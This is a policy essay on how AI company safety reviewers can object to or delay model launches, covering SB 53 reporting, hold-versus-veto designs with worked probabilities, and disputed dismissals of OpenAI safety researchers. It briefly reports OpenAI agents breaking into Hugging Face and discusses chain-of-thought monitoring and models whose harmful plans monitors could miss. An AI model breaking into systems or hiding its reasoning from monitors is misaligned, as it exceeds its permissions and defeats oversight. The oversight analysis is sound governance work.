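California will soon publish a little more. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's attorney general to produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These reports go to the state, so the figures won't include concerns that companies settled internally. If four people write to the attorney general in 2027, companies may have dealt well with hundreds of other concerns, or hardly anyone may have known they could write. With so few cases, the office may also have to leave out most of the detail to avoid identifying anyone. The SEC's reports show that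 an agency can publish every year as required and still drop the most useful number.

SB 53 requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly updates. These would be much more helpful because they cover internal reports, but the public can't see them. A one-page annual summary would reveal no trade secrets, and the company has to collect the material anyway.

### One employee's attempt to stop a contract

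Without figures, outsiders have to rely on individual accounts. One of the most detailed is *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), in which Alex Turner, a former research scientist there, describes trying to stop Google from signing a deal that would let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose. He feared that this would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The account gives only his side and concerns a contract rather than a model launch, but it records whom he approached and how they responded. Someone objecting to a launch would have to persuade many of the same people.

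Turner began in February with a related complaint, about Google's sales of cloud services to immigration agencies. He wrote to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who suggested that he email the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. None of them replied. Turner then asked Dean for a meeting, and they had lunch on 17 March. By then Turner was working on the Pentagon deal and had spent some of his holiday writing a 25-page proposal, with contract terms and a review body for Dean to lead. Dean did not take up the idea of leading it. Turner doesn't disclose what else they discussed.

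Turner then spent a week trying to get the proposal to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, through layers of management. On 1 April he messaged Hassabis directly instead. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but they did not reply to him. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed to like the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. He returned to the two senior staff, asked them to decide whether Hassabis should look at it again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. Again they did not reply. On 27 April, the press reported that Google had signed.

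Turner got further without connections than one might expect. He got lunch with the chief scientist and an answer from the chief executive just by writing to them. But he had no senior sponsor. He thought Dean could easily have put the proposal in front of Hassabis, and without Dean it depended on two busy people who had no duty to answer. He also had about two months, a petition with some 250 signatures and an unusual willingness to bother executives. An evaluator two years out of university, with a launch days away, would have none of these. A formal dissent would have suited Turner's case because someone would have had to tell him no in writing.

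Turner's draft contract might not have changed the outcome even if the policy staff had replied. He thinks the Pentagon would have refused his terms, though Google could then have walked away. He also accepts that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for not replying. A company arguably owes a quicker answer to a safety reviewer, whose job is to find problems, than to a research scientist who has drafted a contract in his spare time. Turner also mentions signs that an internal ethics review had led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract, so objections inside Google may sometimes succeed.

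The step with the most visible effect was a public legal brief, which Dean, Turner and other Google employees signed to support Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The New York Times reported, citing an unnamed former official, that the signatures had made some officials more wary of relying on Google. This fits the view that companies and their customers respond more to outside pressure than to internal memos, although Google and the Pentagon still made their deal.

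Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign over the deal, because Turner would have expected such a threat to produce at least some binding limits. (Dean left Google in August, but Turner notes that no public information connects his departure with the deal.) Turner's inference seems weak to an outsider, because an executive who fought hard in private and lost would leave the same public record as one who did nothing. The same problem affects every attempt to judge internal objections by their visible results.

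### Figures that would settle the question

Two numbers would answer most of it. The first is the share of objections that reached the person who decided on the launch before they decided. The second is the share that altered the decision. Here are invented figures for two companies:

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Written objections to launches in a year | 60 | 60 |
| Reached the decision-maker in time | 20 (33%) | 57 (95%) |
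| Altered the decision | 15 (25%) | 3 (5%) |

At X, leaders acted on three quarters of the objections they saw, but most objections never reached them in time. X mainly needs better internal channels. If all 60 objections had reached leaders in time and they had still acted on three quarters, they would have changed 45 decisions instead of 15. That estimate is probably too high, because managers may have filtered out some of the weaker objections. At Y, nearly every objection already reaches leaders, so a new hotline would achieve almost nothing. Anyone who distrusts Y's leaders would want independent reviewers or legal protection for staff who take their objections outside the company.

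Y's leaders might have been right to reject 54 of the 57, though. To find out, the company could ask outside experts to re-examine a random selection of overruled objections a year later, without telling them how the launch turned out. The selection would need to be random because a company would prefer to show the experts the objections that now look silly.

A company would also have to define what counts as changing a decision. Changes to wording alone should not count, or the company could claim success for trivial edits. It could report separately how many objections led it to cancel a launch, delay it, restrict access to the model, add a safeguard or run another test.

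Neither number includes the objections that people kept to themselves. An anonymous survey could ask reviewers whether they had a serious concern about a launch in the past year and did not raise it. If 5 in 100 say yes, the 60 written objections are probably a fair picture of what reviewers think. If 50 do, the company's records are missing many of their concerns.

Small numbers would be less of a problem here than at the NRC. With 60 objections a year, the margin of error would run from about 16% to 37% for X's 25% and from about 2% to 14% for Y's 5%, so one year of data would be enough to tell the two companies apart. The main work would be logging the dates when the reviewer filed each objection, when the decision-maker received it and when the decision-maker approved the launch.

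## Should an objection advise, delay or block a launch?

If leaders at the invented Company Y rejected many sound objections, its reviewers would have needed some power over the launch itself. There are several useful powers between advice and a veto, though people often argue as if those were the only two options.

### From recorded advice to a veto

| Power | Effect of an objection | Who can let the launch go ahead |
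|---|---|---|
| Recorded advice | It goes on file with the launch papers | The executive, at any time |
| Duty to answer | A named executive must reply in writing | The executive, after replying |
| Automatic hold | The launch stops until someone senior has heard the objection | That senior person |
| Hold needing several reviewers | The same, but only if two or more reviewers object | That senior person |
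| Veto | The launch stops until the objector withdraws | The objector |

A hold and a veto both stop the launch when a reviewer objects, but they differ in who can restart it. Under a hold, the leaders still make the decision, a little later and perhaps with more information, whereas a veto gives the decision to the reviewer.

A duty to answer an objection can also delay a launch. If the chief executive has to reply before the launch, as in the three-day procedure described earlier, and he misses the deadline, the launch has to wait until he replies.

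### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm than it costs:

probability of harm × size of the harm × chance that the delay prevents it > cost of the delay

Suppose the evaluator who wanted 200 attempts at the cyberattack step puts the chance that the launch leads to a $500 million attack at 2%, and thinks a delay for more testing has an even chance of preventing it. The expected benefit of the delay is 0.02 × $500 million × 0.5, or $5 million. If each day of delay costs the company and its customers $1 million, she can justify a three-day delay but not a thirty-day one.

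Her manager may put the probability at 0.1%, which cuts the expected benefit to $250,000. The formula can't settle who is right, but it narrows the disagreement to whether the probability is above a threshold. A three-day delay is worthwhile above 1.2%, and a thirty-day delay only above 12%.

It is easy to forget to ask how likely a delay is to prevent the harm. If nobody runs a test or improves a safeguard during the delay, the harm happens a few days later. An objector should therefore say what she wants done with the time.

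The two sides also count different costs. If the company would bear only a tenth of the $500 million, through lawsuits and lost customers, its expected benefit from the delay is $500,000, and an honest executive looking after shareholders would launch. The reviewer is biased toward delay because she bears very little of the cost of waiting.

How much a developer loses by holding back a launch varies a good deal. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down for safety hurts them competitively. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company recovers some of the loss because responsible practices attract recruits and competitors then copy those practices. He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in believing this, but it is plausible at least for recruiting safety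 researchers. The loss also depends on timing. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its predecessor was less than a month old, and Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the world could manage without one version.

### Five reviewers and one launch

Suppose five reviewers examine every launch. Each objects to 5% of safe launches and 60% of unsafe ones, and they make their mistakes independently.

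If any one of five safety staff can block a launch, a safe launch goes ahead only when none of them objects. If they judge independently and each objects to 5% of safe launches, all five will let a safe launch through 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so the company will block 23% of its safe launches. An unsafe launch goes ahead only if all five miss the danger. If each has a 40% chance of missing it, that happens about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

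| Objections needed to stop a launch | Safe launches stopped | Unsafe launches stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 99% |
| Two | 2% | 91% |
| Three | 0.1% | 68% |

Whether to require a second objection before stopping a launch depends on what a stop costs. Suppose that 10 of every 100 launches are unsafe. Requiring two objections instead of one then avoids stopping about 18 safe launches but lets through, on average, 0.8 more unsafe ones. If a stop always prevents the harm, the second objection is worth requiring only when an unsafe launch does less than about 25 times as much damage as a stop costs. That limit is about $75 million of damage for a three-day hold costing $3 million, and about $750 million for a month's stop costing $30 million.

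If a model might do $200 million of damage, one reviewer should be able to delay its launch by three days but not by a month.

### Shared evidence and shared pressure

These figures are too optimistic because reviewers at one company usually read the same test results, so their mistakes aren't independent. Suppose a weak test misses the danger in a third of unsafe models, and nobody objects to those. For the other two thirds, each reviewer objects 90% of the time. Each reviewer still objects to 60% of unsafe launches, but letting any one of five stop a launch would block 67% of them instead of 99%. Hiring ten more reviewers to read the same results would make almost no difference.

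Reviewers who rely on the same evidence can also raise the same false alarms. If a faulty test makes 5% of safe models look dangerous and all five reviewers believe it, the company will stop those launches whether it requires one objection or two.

A company can reduce this problem by giving reviewers different evidence. One could run the automated tests, another could spend a day talking to the model, and a third could study how people used the previous version. The night before the Challenger launch, everyone was looking at the same list of flights with O-ring damage. A colleague with the records of every flight would have been more useful than another engineer with the same list.

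Pressure on reviewers can defeat a rule that requires two objections much more easily than a rule that requires one. Suppose that reviewers' bonuses depend on the launch date, and that each reviewer now objects to only 20% of unsafe launches. If one objection is enough to block a launch, the company still stops 67% of the unsafe ones. If two are required, it stops 26%. Under the two-objection rule, the first objector also has to find a colleague willing to take the same risk, and a colleague who agrees with her may still decline.

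Reviewers could write down their judgements separately before they meet, so that nobody can wait to see what the others say. This would help reduce conformity, but it wouldn't stop them all being misled by the same bad test results.

### The unilateralist's curse

The 23% of safe launches that a single objection stops illustrate a more general problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which each member can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each misjudges the value of the action by a random amount. The person who most overestimates its value is the one who takes it. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose error is big enough to make them act, even if the group's average judgement is right.

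The same thing happens in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who each have a veto. If each reviewer can veto a launch, the most pessimistic one decides whether it goes ahead.

Let V be the true value of a launch, measured in units of a reviewer's typical error (one standard deviation), and let F(−V) be the chance that one reviewer's error is bad enough to make the launch look harmful. The chance that at least one of N reviewers blocks it is

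1 − (1 − F(−V))ᴺ

If a launch has a value of 1 and reviewers estimate that value with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, each reviewer has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the launch harmful. The chance that at least one reviewer blocks it is 58% with five reviewers and 97% with twenty, so a company that gave every safety employee a veto would release very little.

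One remedy is for people with this power to use it more cautiously. A reviewer could ask what it would mean if she were the only one in the group who wanted to stop the launch. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, actions are as likely to be good as bad. If two people can each act alone, each should act only if the action's value seems to be above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. By symmetry, if four reviewers each have a veto, a reviewer should block a launch only if its value seems to be below −1, even though any launch that seems to be below zero looks harmful to her.

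This advice is reasonable if the other reviewers have seen similar evidence, but poor for an evaluator whose test results nobody else has seen. She should share them before she concludes anything from the other reviewers' silence.

Another remedy is to let one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest member decide would remove the group's bias, provided that members have no bias of their own. This supports letting leaders decide, but a chief executive with a large shareholding and a launch date to meet does not meet the condition of having no bias.

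A majority vote does better in their model, because one extreme judgement can't determine the result. But the model assumes that people overestimate and underestimate equally often. The five reviewers in the earlier example miss 40% of unsafe launches and wrongly object to only 5% of safe ones, so they lean towards letting launches through. A majority vote among them would miss about a third of the unsafe launches.

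The same paper contains the best reply to its own argument. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many people who acted alone against their peers' judgement seem to have done good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. If other forces already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may bring the amount of such action closer to the right level. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to the paper, emphasizes that concession. The point applies rather well to safety reviewers, since fear for their pay and careers already stops them from raising some objections. A company that removed that fear would have more reason to worry about the curse.

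### Stop-work authority offshore

Since 2013, American rules have required offshore oil and gas companies to let workers stop dangerous work. Reuters Events' *Personnel to get stop-work authority under strengthened SEMS II* describes the change as part of the regulator's effort to root out complacency. eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* covers everyone working on a facility, including contractors. They may stop work or decline a task "without fear of reprisal" when they see an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm.

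Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge of the job makes sure the crew stops in an orderly way, since an abrupt halt can be dangerous. Work resumes when the one person designated to hold "ultimate work authority" determines that there is no danger or that it has passed. That decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable. Everyone must know at all times who this person is, and new workers learn the procedure during orientation.

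The most junior person on an oil rig can start a hold on work, but only one senior person can end it. A roustabout doesn't have to prove that the equipment will fail or persuade his supervisor before he stops work. But he can't keep the rig idle if he disagrees with the senior person's decision to resume.

This power is harder to apply to launches than to drilling. A worker who smells gas has evidence that others can check within minutes, but an evaluator may be worried about something that 1 in 10,000 users will do months from now. A test of "imminent" risk would exclude most of what she finds, so an AI company would have to write a different one, such as credible evidence that a model has passed a threshold or that a required safeguard doesn't work. Even on a rig, the designated person may be under pressure to keep drilling, just as an executive may be under pressure to launch. Workers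 also may not use the right they have on paper. A new worker may hesitate to stop a rig that costs several hundred thousand dollars a day, even if he was told at orientation that he could.

### Boeing's certification staff after the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of aircraft certification to units within the manufacturers, so Boeing pays engineers to check its own designs on the government's behalf. These engineers are closer to having a veto than a rig worker is, because Boeing needs their findings to get its aircraft certified.

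Congress changed the system in December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that the act made it unlawful to interfere with these employees' duties, including by putting undue pressure on them or giving them unrelated work. The FAA must now approve each member of the unit directly and appoint safety advisors to stay in contact with the members. Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform* reports that the FAA can also seek civil penalties against supervisors who press unit members to approve something. Congress also ordered an independent review of Boeing's unit.

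The act, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines interference in two ways. One is "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the employee's work. The other is the presence of other duties that conflict with certification.

The second definition would be useful at an AI company because it catches a problem before anyone misbehaves. A reviewer who spends half her week building the product has conflicting duties even if her manager is pleasant. The first definition is weaker because a manager who never raises his voice, but gives the objector a mediocre rating nine months later, has probably done nothing blatant. The comparison of performance ratings suggested earlier would be more likely to catch him.

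Congress still lets aircraft manufacturers employ the people who check their work, but it gave the FAA a say in who is chosen. No outside body plays that role for safety reviewers at AI companies. If a company gave its reviewers a veto over launches, it could still choose their successors, and it would be tempted to pick people who would rarely use the veto.

### Holds at AI companies

Most published powers to stop an AI launch belong to committees and executives. At Google DeepMind, a version of the safety framework quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) had governance bodies, such as its safety councils, approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that Kolter, the committee's chair, would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release,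 citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

That silence makes the committee's power hard to assess, because a committee that never stops a release may be overseeing a very careful company or approving whatever it receives. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee delayed each year without naming them.

Working staff at OpenAI have a kind of hold over training under the 30-minute rule for security alarms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

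The most important feature of the 30-minute rule is that it puts the burden of proof on the people at OpenAI who want to continue. They have to show that the alarm is false, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to show that the booster would fail. A launch rule could work like OpenAI's. If a reviewer produced credible evidence that a safeguard had failed, the launch team would have to wait unless it could show by a deadline that the safeguard worked.

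Anthropic is trying a delay that doesn't depend on anyone objecting. Lotz reports that after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving future models' capabilities. This experimental wait does not apply to launches, but a fixed pause between the final test results and a launch would have a great advantage over a hold, because nobody could be punished for causing it. However, it would delay every launch, including those that worried no one.

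### How leaders can get around advice and vetoes

An executive can ignore advice without consequences for himself. When Jen Gennai overruled her own group's evaluation of Bard, she did not have to persuade its members or answer them in public. A duty to answer makes ignoring an objection slightly harder, because the executive has to give a reason under his own name. But leaders who have already made up their minds can write a fluent page of reasons in an afternoon, and a company under competitive pressure may soon reuse a standard paragraph for every objection.

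People who want the launch can't ignore a veto, so they have to press the person who holds it to withdraw it. Thiokol in effect had a veto over the Challenger launch, and its managers gave it up within about half an hour of Marshall's challenge. The engineers who still disagreed had no power to block the launch themselves. If one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had held the veto, it might have saved the crew, but the pressure would then have fallen on him, and he had less standing than his managers to resist it.

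A veto also shifts blame to the reviewer. If she can block any launch, her silence looks like approval, and after an accident the chief executive can say that safety staff raised no objection, even if she had only four days and weak tools for the review. Knowing she could be blamed, she might block anything she was unsure about or leave the job to someone less worried. Under a hold, the executive who restarts the launch signs for that decision, so he remains responsible.

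Supporters of a veto can reply that reviewers face pressure whatever power they have, and that a hold is useless against leaders who don't listen. At Company Y, each of the 54 rejected objections would have caused only a short delay. The case for a veto is particularly good when a launch can't be undone, because a wrongly delayed launch can still happen later. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, but a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

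Someone other than the chief executive should be able to block those launches indefinitely. A board committee is a better choice than a single reviewer, because the chief executive can't cut its members' bonuses and it would block a safe launch only if several people were wrong. The committee would still depend on what reviewers tell it, so reviewers would need a way to delay a launch long enough for the committee to hear them.

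### A short hold for one reviewer

A company can make holds easy to start if it keeps them short. If any one of the five independent reviewers above could stop a launch for three days, 23% of safe launches would be delayed, and the average delay across all safe launches would be about 16 hours. If each stop lasted a month, the average would be almost a week. A compulsory three-day wait before every launch would put the average between these two, at three days, and would spare reviewers from having to come forward.

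A company could let one reviewer start a three-day hold and two reviewers together extend it to two weeks. After that, only the board committee could prolong it. The company would have to prevent reviewers from stacking holds, because five consecutive three-day holds could delay a launch by fifteen days. It could allow one hold per issue and require new evidence for another. Pressure would still make it harder to find a second reviewer, so the first should be able to send her evidence to the committee even if no colleague will join her.

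How the hold ends matters as much as how long it lasts. If it expires automatically after three days, an executive can wait it out without reading the objection. If it ends only when he signs a written answer, he has a strong reason to read the objection on the first day. Rigs have a similar requirement, under which the person with ultimate work authority must record the decision to restart.

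## Can retaliation be told apart from enforcing confidentiality?

A reviewer who wins a three-day hold on a launch can be fired a month later for a different stated reason. At AI companies that reason has more than once been a breach of confidentiality, partly because staff who worry about safety often talk to outside researchers. A company may lawfully punish an employee for a leak but not for a protected disclosure, and the same employee can do both in one week. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is probably the best-documented dispute of this kind, and outsiders still can't tell whether it was retaliation.

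### What the three researchers had objected to

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper arguing that the industry should preserve this ability. Jasmine Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI and several competitors.

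Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026, some AI staff were discussing model designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and sent him a copy that left out company secrets.

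Korbak's main disagreement was about outside investigators. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company agreed to let METR investigate. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access, while a vice-president, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak messaged him through OpenAI's system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

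Wang and more than a thousand other AI company staff had signed a letter calling for slower development. All three also criticised the industry in public. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Balesni, while still an employee, put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The three mostly objected to how companies design and oversee models, and no one has reported that they tried to stop a particular launch. But a reviewer who wanted to stop one would need the same freedom to argue with executives and consult outside experts.

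### From a news story to three dismissals

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak. It also had other reasons to worry about its secrets. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive discussions in an OpenAI meeting room.

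In September OpenAI's security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the team suspected that Greenblatt was responsible for the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. Some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

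The three describe being given different reasons, according to the Journal and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing. He had been the technical contact for METR's investigation, so talking to METR was part of his job.
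- Balesni says he heard in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang says the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed access for work and had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, reported it immediately.

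The following week they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. They also wanted clear rules about working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

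OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. They said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas, and agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to keeping models monitorable.

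### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

The two sides disagree about most of the case, but neither disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three after one investigation, that all three had openly criticised the direction of AI development, or that Korbak and Balesni had used Signal to talk to Greenblatt.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle secrets? | They never shared confidential information outside the company | They broke policy more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator | Which information, and who received it |
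| Did Signal matter? | Leaders cited disappearing messages to Balesni and Korbak | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason | Whether other staff used it without punishment |
| Did the email access matter? | It was the reason Wang was given | The access itself was not a problem | What Wang did wrong, in OpenAI's view |
| Did their views on safety matter? | The stated reasons were pretexts | No | Who made the decision, and what they wrote to one another |

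Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that the reasons look like pretexts because they were weak and different for each person, although OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour. The timing does suggest a joint decision, but one investigation can find three people breaking three different rules, so the different reasons are weaker evidence of pretext than he implies. Wang's case is harder to explain. If OpenAI had no problem with her access to the inbox, either it objected to something else she did there or the reason it gave her was not the real one.

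Everyone dismissed was outspoken, but this is weak evidence of retaliation unless we know whom OpenAI investigated and why. People who talk to outside safety researchers are more likely to be critics, so an honest leak inquiry could easily have the same result. Suppose a company has 200 researchers, 20 of them outspoken. If it dismissed three at random, the chance that all three would be outspoken is about 1 in 1,150. If it instead chose the three at random from 12 people who had messaged a particular safety researcher outside the company, and 10 of those 12 were outspoken, the chance would be 55%.

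Besides being retaliatory or justified, a dismissal could be an honest mistake. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni saying that part of him hoped it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Such a mistake would be unfair to the researchers but probably legal under at-will employment.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November, but no answer seems to have become public by early December, nor does any lawsuit by the researchers.

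The Democrats' letter also cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, this is a much clearer example of an overruled safety warning than anything known about the three dismissals.

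### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to protect its models and methods from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a serious security incident, he shared it with the board. According to Aschenbrenner, whose account Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8*, HR gave him an official warning for sharing the memo and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

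OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. About six months earlier, he had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers. He calls it a harmless brainstorming document and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had removed sensitive material before sharing it. He also told Patel that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. *OpenAI #8* quotes his claim that he was told he was being fired, rather than warned, "because of the security memo". OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

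Aschenbrenner at least knew which document he was accused of leaking, so outsiders could judge the accusation. Many thought the accusation was weak, and Mowshowitz writes that giving an explicit reason made OpenAI look worse. A company's lawyers could easily conclude that explaining less is safer, and OpenAI has explained less about the 2026 dismissals.

In the other dispute, which did not involve confidentiality, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature for sexual conversations with adults. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against him.

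Her case is closer to a reviewer's than the other two because she objected to a particular launch. It is also harder for an outsider to judge, because a company has to investigate a discrimination complaint whatever the accused person thinks of its products, and the person who complained has a right to privacy. The most useful fact would be when the complaint was made. If the male employee complained before she first objected, OpenAI's account is much easier to believe than if he complained afterward. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

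### The October dismissals under California's test

Each researcher would win under California's SB 53 only if they were a covered employee, their protected report contributed to the dismissal, and OpenAI failed to prove its defence.

Balesni and Korbak probably qualify as covered employees. Both worked on safety and said they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. Wang also worked on safety, but whether she qualifies depends on her exact duties. The Institute for Law and AI notes that these rules apply only to people whose employment contracts are under California law, so a contract under another state's or country's law could end a claim immediately.

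The researchers would have the most difficulty showing that they made a protected report. Balesni took his proposal to a board member and a senior executive, who are probably the right sort of people to receive a report. But the law protects a report of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a suspected breach of law, and a proposal that the whole industry should avoid opaque designs may be too general. He would have a much better case if he also told the board member that OpenAI was already training a model whose plans for a cyberattack the company's monitors would miss.

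Korbak's complaint that METR would not get enough access was about an investigation, so he would have to connect it to a danger or to a misleading public statement. Wang's signature on an open letter revealed nothing about OpenAI in particular, so she might have a stronger claim under a separate California law that bars employers from punishing political activity.

None of the three could easily claim legal protection for their conversations with METR or Greenblatt. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside safety groups. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Even if that was the true and only reason, OpenAI may not have broken any law.

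**Contributing factor.** Suppose a court found that Balesni's talk with the board member was a protected report. The timing would help his case, since OpenAI dismissed him within about two months of the talk. Emails would help more if they showed that the people who decided to dismiss him knew about the talk and resented it. OpenAI could respond that the leak story, which came between the talk and the dismissal, gave it an independent reason to investigate. It could also show that it had tolerated very sharp public criticism from Korbak and had trusted him to work with METR.

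OpenAI would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him even if he had not made the report. It would need the written policy, proof that he had broken it, and records of how it treated others who did the same. The Journal reports that investigators interviewed people besides these three. If five others had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, using Signal would be a poor explanation for the dismissals.

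This burden of proof can decide a case when the facts are uncertain. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that the report contributed to Balesni's dismissal, and also 60% likely that OpenAI would have dismissed him anyway. Balesni wins, because the first figure is above 50% and the second is too low to meet the "clear and convincing" standard. (Courts don't put a number on that standard, but 75% is a reasonable guess.) If OpenAI only had to show that it would more likely than not have dismissed him anyway, he would lose on the same evidence.

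Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted messages to prove whether the researchers leaked anything. Since OpenAI would have the heavier burden of proof at that stage, the missing messages should hurt its case more, unless the court thinks that someone deleted them because they expected a lawsuit. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is a believable explanation, especially for people who handle sensitive information.

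### How retaliation claims have turned out elsewhere

Employees who expose fraud often say their employers punished them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and were publicly named, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure, or seen their duties change significantly.

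That figure would be a misleading estimate of what happens to all objectors. It covers people who exposed serious fraud and whose names became public, so it excludes everyone whose manager quietly fixed the problem. It also depends largely on the employees' own accounts. But most of these employees had made allegations that led to lawsuits or enforcement, and being right doesn't seem to have protected them very well.

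Few people who sue for retaliation have won. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the Act's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage, which is an OSHA investigation, and 6.5% of the appeals that administrative law judges decided.

Employees whose claims failed, over 90% of the total, may still have been right about why they lost their jobs. Moberly found that many claims failed on legal points, such as whether the Act covered the employer or whether the employee had met the 90-day deadline, before anyone seriously considered the employer's motive. Strong claims are also more likely to settle, which removes them from the statistics. Under SB 53, a court could also reject the October researchers' claims on a legal point, such as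 METR being the wrong recipient, without deciding why OpenAI fired them.

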